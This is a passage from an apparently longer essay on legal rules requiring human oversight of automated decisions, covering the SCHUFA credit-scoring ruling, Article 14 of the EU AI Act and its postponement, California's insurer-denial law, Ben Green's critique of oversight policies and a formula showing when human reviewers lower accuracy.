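In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

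Article 22 applied only if there was a decision that rested solely on automated processing and significantly affected the applicant. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

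The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The applicant would have nobody to ask, like the refused applicant in the bank example. The court resolved this by looking at who had real authority instead of who had signed.

Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but it needs one of the exceptions. The court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

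It is still unclear how a court should decide whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The bank could argue that most of them had low incomes and that it would have refused them anyway. It could test this by having officers decide a sample of these files with the score hidden. If they refused 95 in 100, the score would have little effect on the outcomes, but if they refused 60, it would be changing more than a third of them. The ruling doesn't require any such test, so a court may have to infer the score's influence from how often the bank's decisions agree with it, which is weak evidence.

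### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make high-risk systems, including those used to judge creditworthiness, job applications and claims for public benefits. These companies must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system.

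Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A related provision requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

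None of this applies yet to lenders or employers. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force days earlier, on 27 July. National Law Review reports that it gave stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement until 2 December 2027 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Article 14. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the same date and notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Until December 2027, an applicant refused by software has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

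Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision. The duty to stay aware of overreliance is the clearest example. Analysts in the farming trial who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest, so an on-screen warning would change little, even though it would satisfy a lenient reading of Article 14. A stricter regulator could ask the maker for evidence that typical overseers catch planted errors.

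### California's rule for refusing treatment

California has taken a narrower approach with its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. The law bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide that. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

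This ban is easier to enforce than a general duty of effective oversight, because an inspector can check who made the decision and whether she opened the file. Doctors who sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's did, could hardly claim to have considered any patient's history. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals, so the ban adds human work only where a mistake would deprive a patient of care. Its weakness is that the doctor may read the software's recommendation first. The law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases a doctor may decide in a day.

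The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a broader version for the US federal government. An identifiable official would review any life-altering decision that a government AI system makes and document the reasons for approving or rejecting it. Agencies would publish lists of the systems they use, along with each system's known limits and how to appeal its decisions. Written reasons give citizens something to contest. But they are weak evidence that the official thought independently, since most of the farming analysts justified their choices with the agent's own arguments.

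### Rules that can make bad systems respectable

Ben Green, a researcher in technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a human will check it, and can blame the human when the check fails. The rule can then cause harm, because without it the agency might have had to reject the system.

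Green's alternative moves the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that many agencies would automate anyway. The Robodebt scheme deliberately kept staff out of the process, so it did not depend on the promise of a human check. In such cases, even a weak check may stop some mistakes, and a named official gives the public someone to question. Defenders can add that a demanding rule would exclude some bad systems. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed childcare benefit applications never learned why the model had flagged a family. Such a system would have difficulty meeting Article 14's requirement that overseers can interpret its output.

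That second reply depends on enforcement. For most of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, the maker assesses its own compliance, and it has little reason to conclude that nobody could supervise its product. Green's demand for evidence before adoption and the defenders' demand for strict rules lead to much the same test, in which typical staff with their normal workload have to find planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to keep human oversight, similarly complain that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible at all.

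### When a required human makes decisions worse

Even a conscientious and well-supported person can lower the quality of decisions if the software is much better at them. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. With two people and one AI deciding by majority, which is what the tie-breaking procedure amounts to, the chance of a correct answer is

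*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

where *p* is each person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's, and all three make independent mistakes. For the hotel reviews this gives about 69%, so adding the people would cost 18 points. For a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, it gives about 95%, which is better than either could do alone.

Setting the formula equal to *a* shows where the benefit ends. Two people improve on the AI only if its accuracy is below

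*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

If each person is right 80% of the time, they help as long as the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. People and AI tend to make some of the same mistakes, which usually lowers the limit. A law that requires human participation may therefore improve decisions when it passes but worsen them a few years later, as AI becomes more accurate.

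The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial may already have been close to that point. The AI alone averaged 87%, slightly above both groups of doctors who used it, though the difference was not significant. Seeing the AI's analysis lowered doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised them in 36%.

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve people in decisions. A public may reasonably want a judge to pass sentence even if software would predict reoffending better, because a sentence also expresses what the public thinks the offender deserves. An organisation may also accept somewhat worse decisions now to keep staff who could take over later. But the people harmed by those decisions are often patients or applicants, and they should at least know how much worse the decisions are. Lawmakers who require a human for accuracy should have to review the requirement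 as the software improves. If their reason is legitimacy, they should say so and not promise fewer mistakes.

The formula also assumes that everyone has the same information. A loan officer who can call the applicant may learn that last year's missing income was due to maternity leave. She can then correct a decision that even a far more accurate system would get wrong every time without that fact. She loses this advantage if a rule requires her signature but leaves her no time to call.
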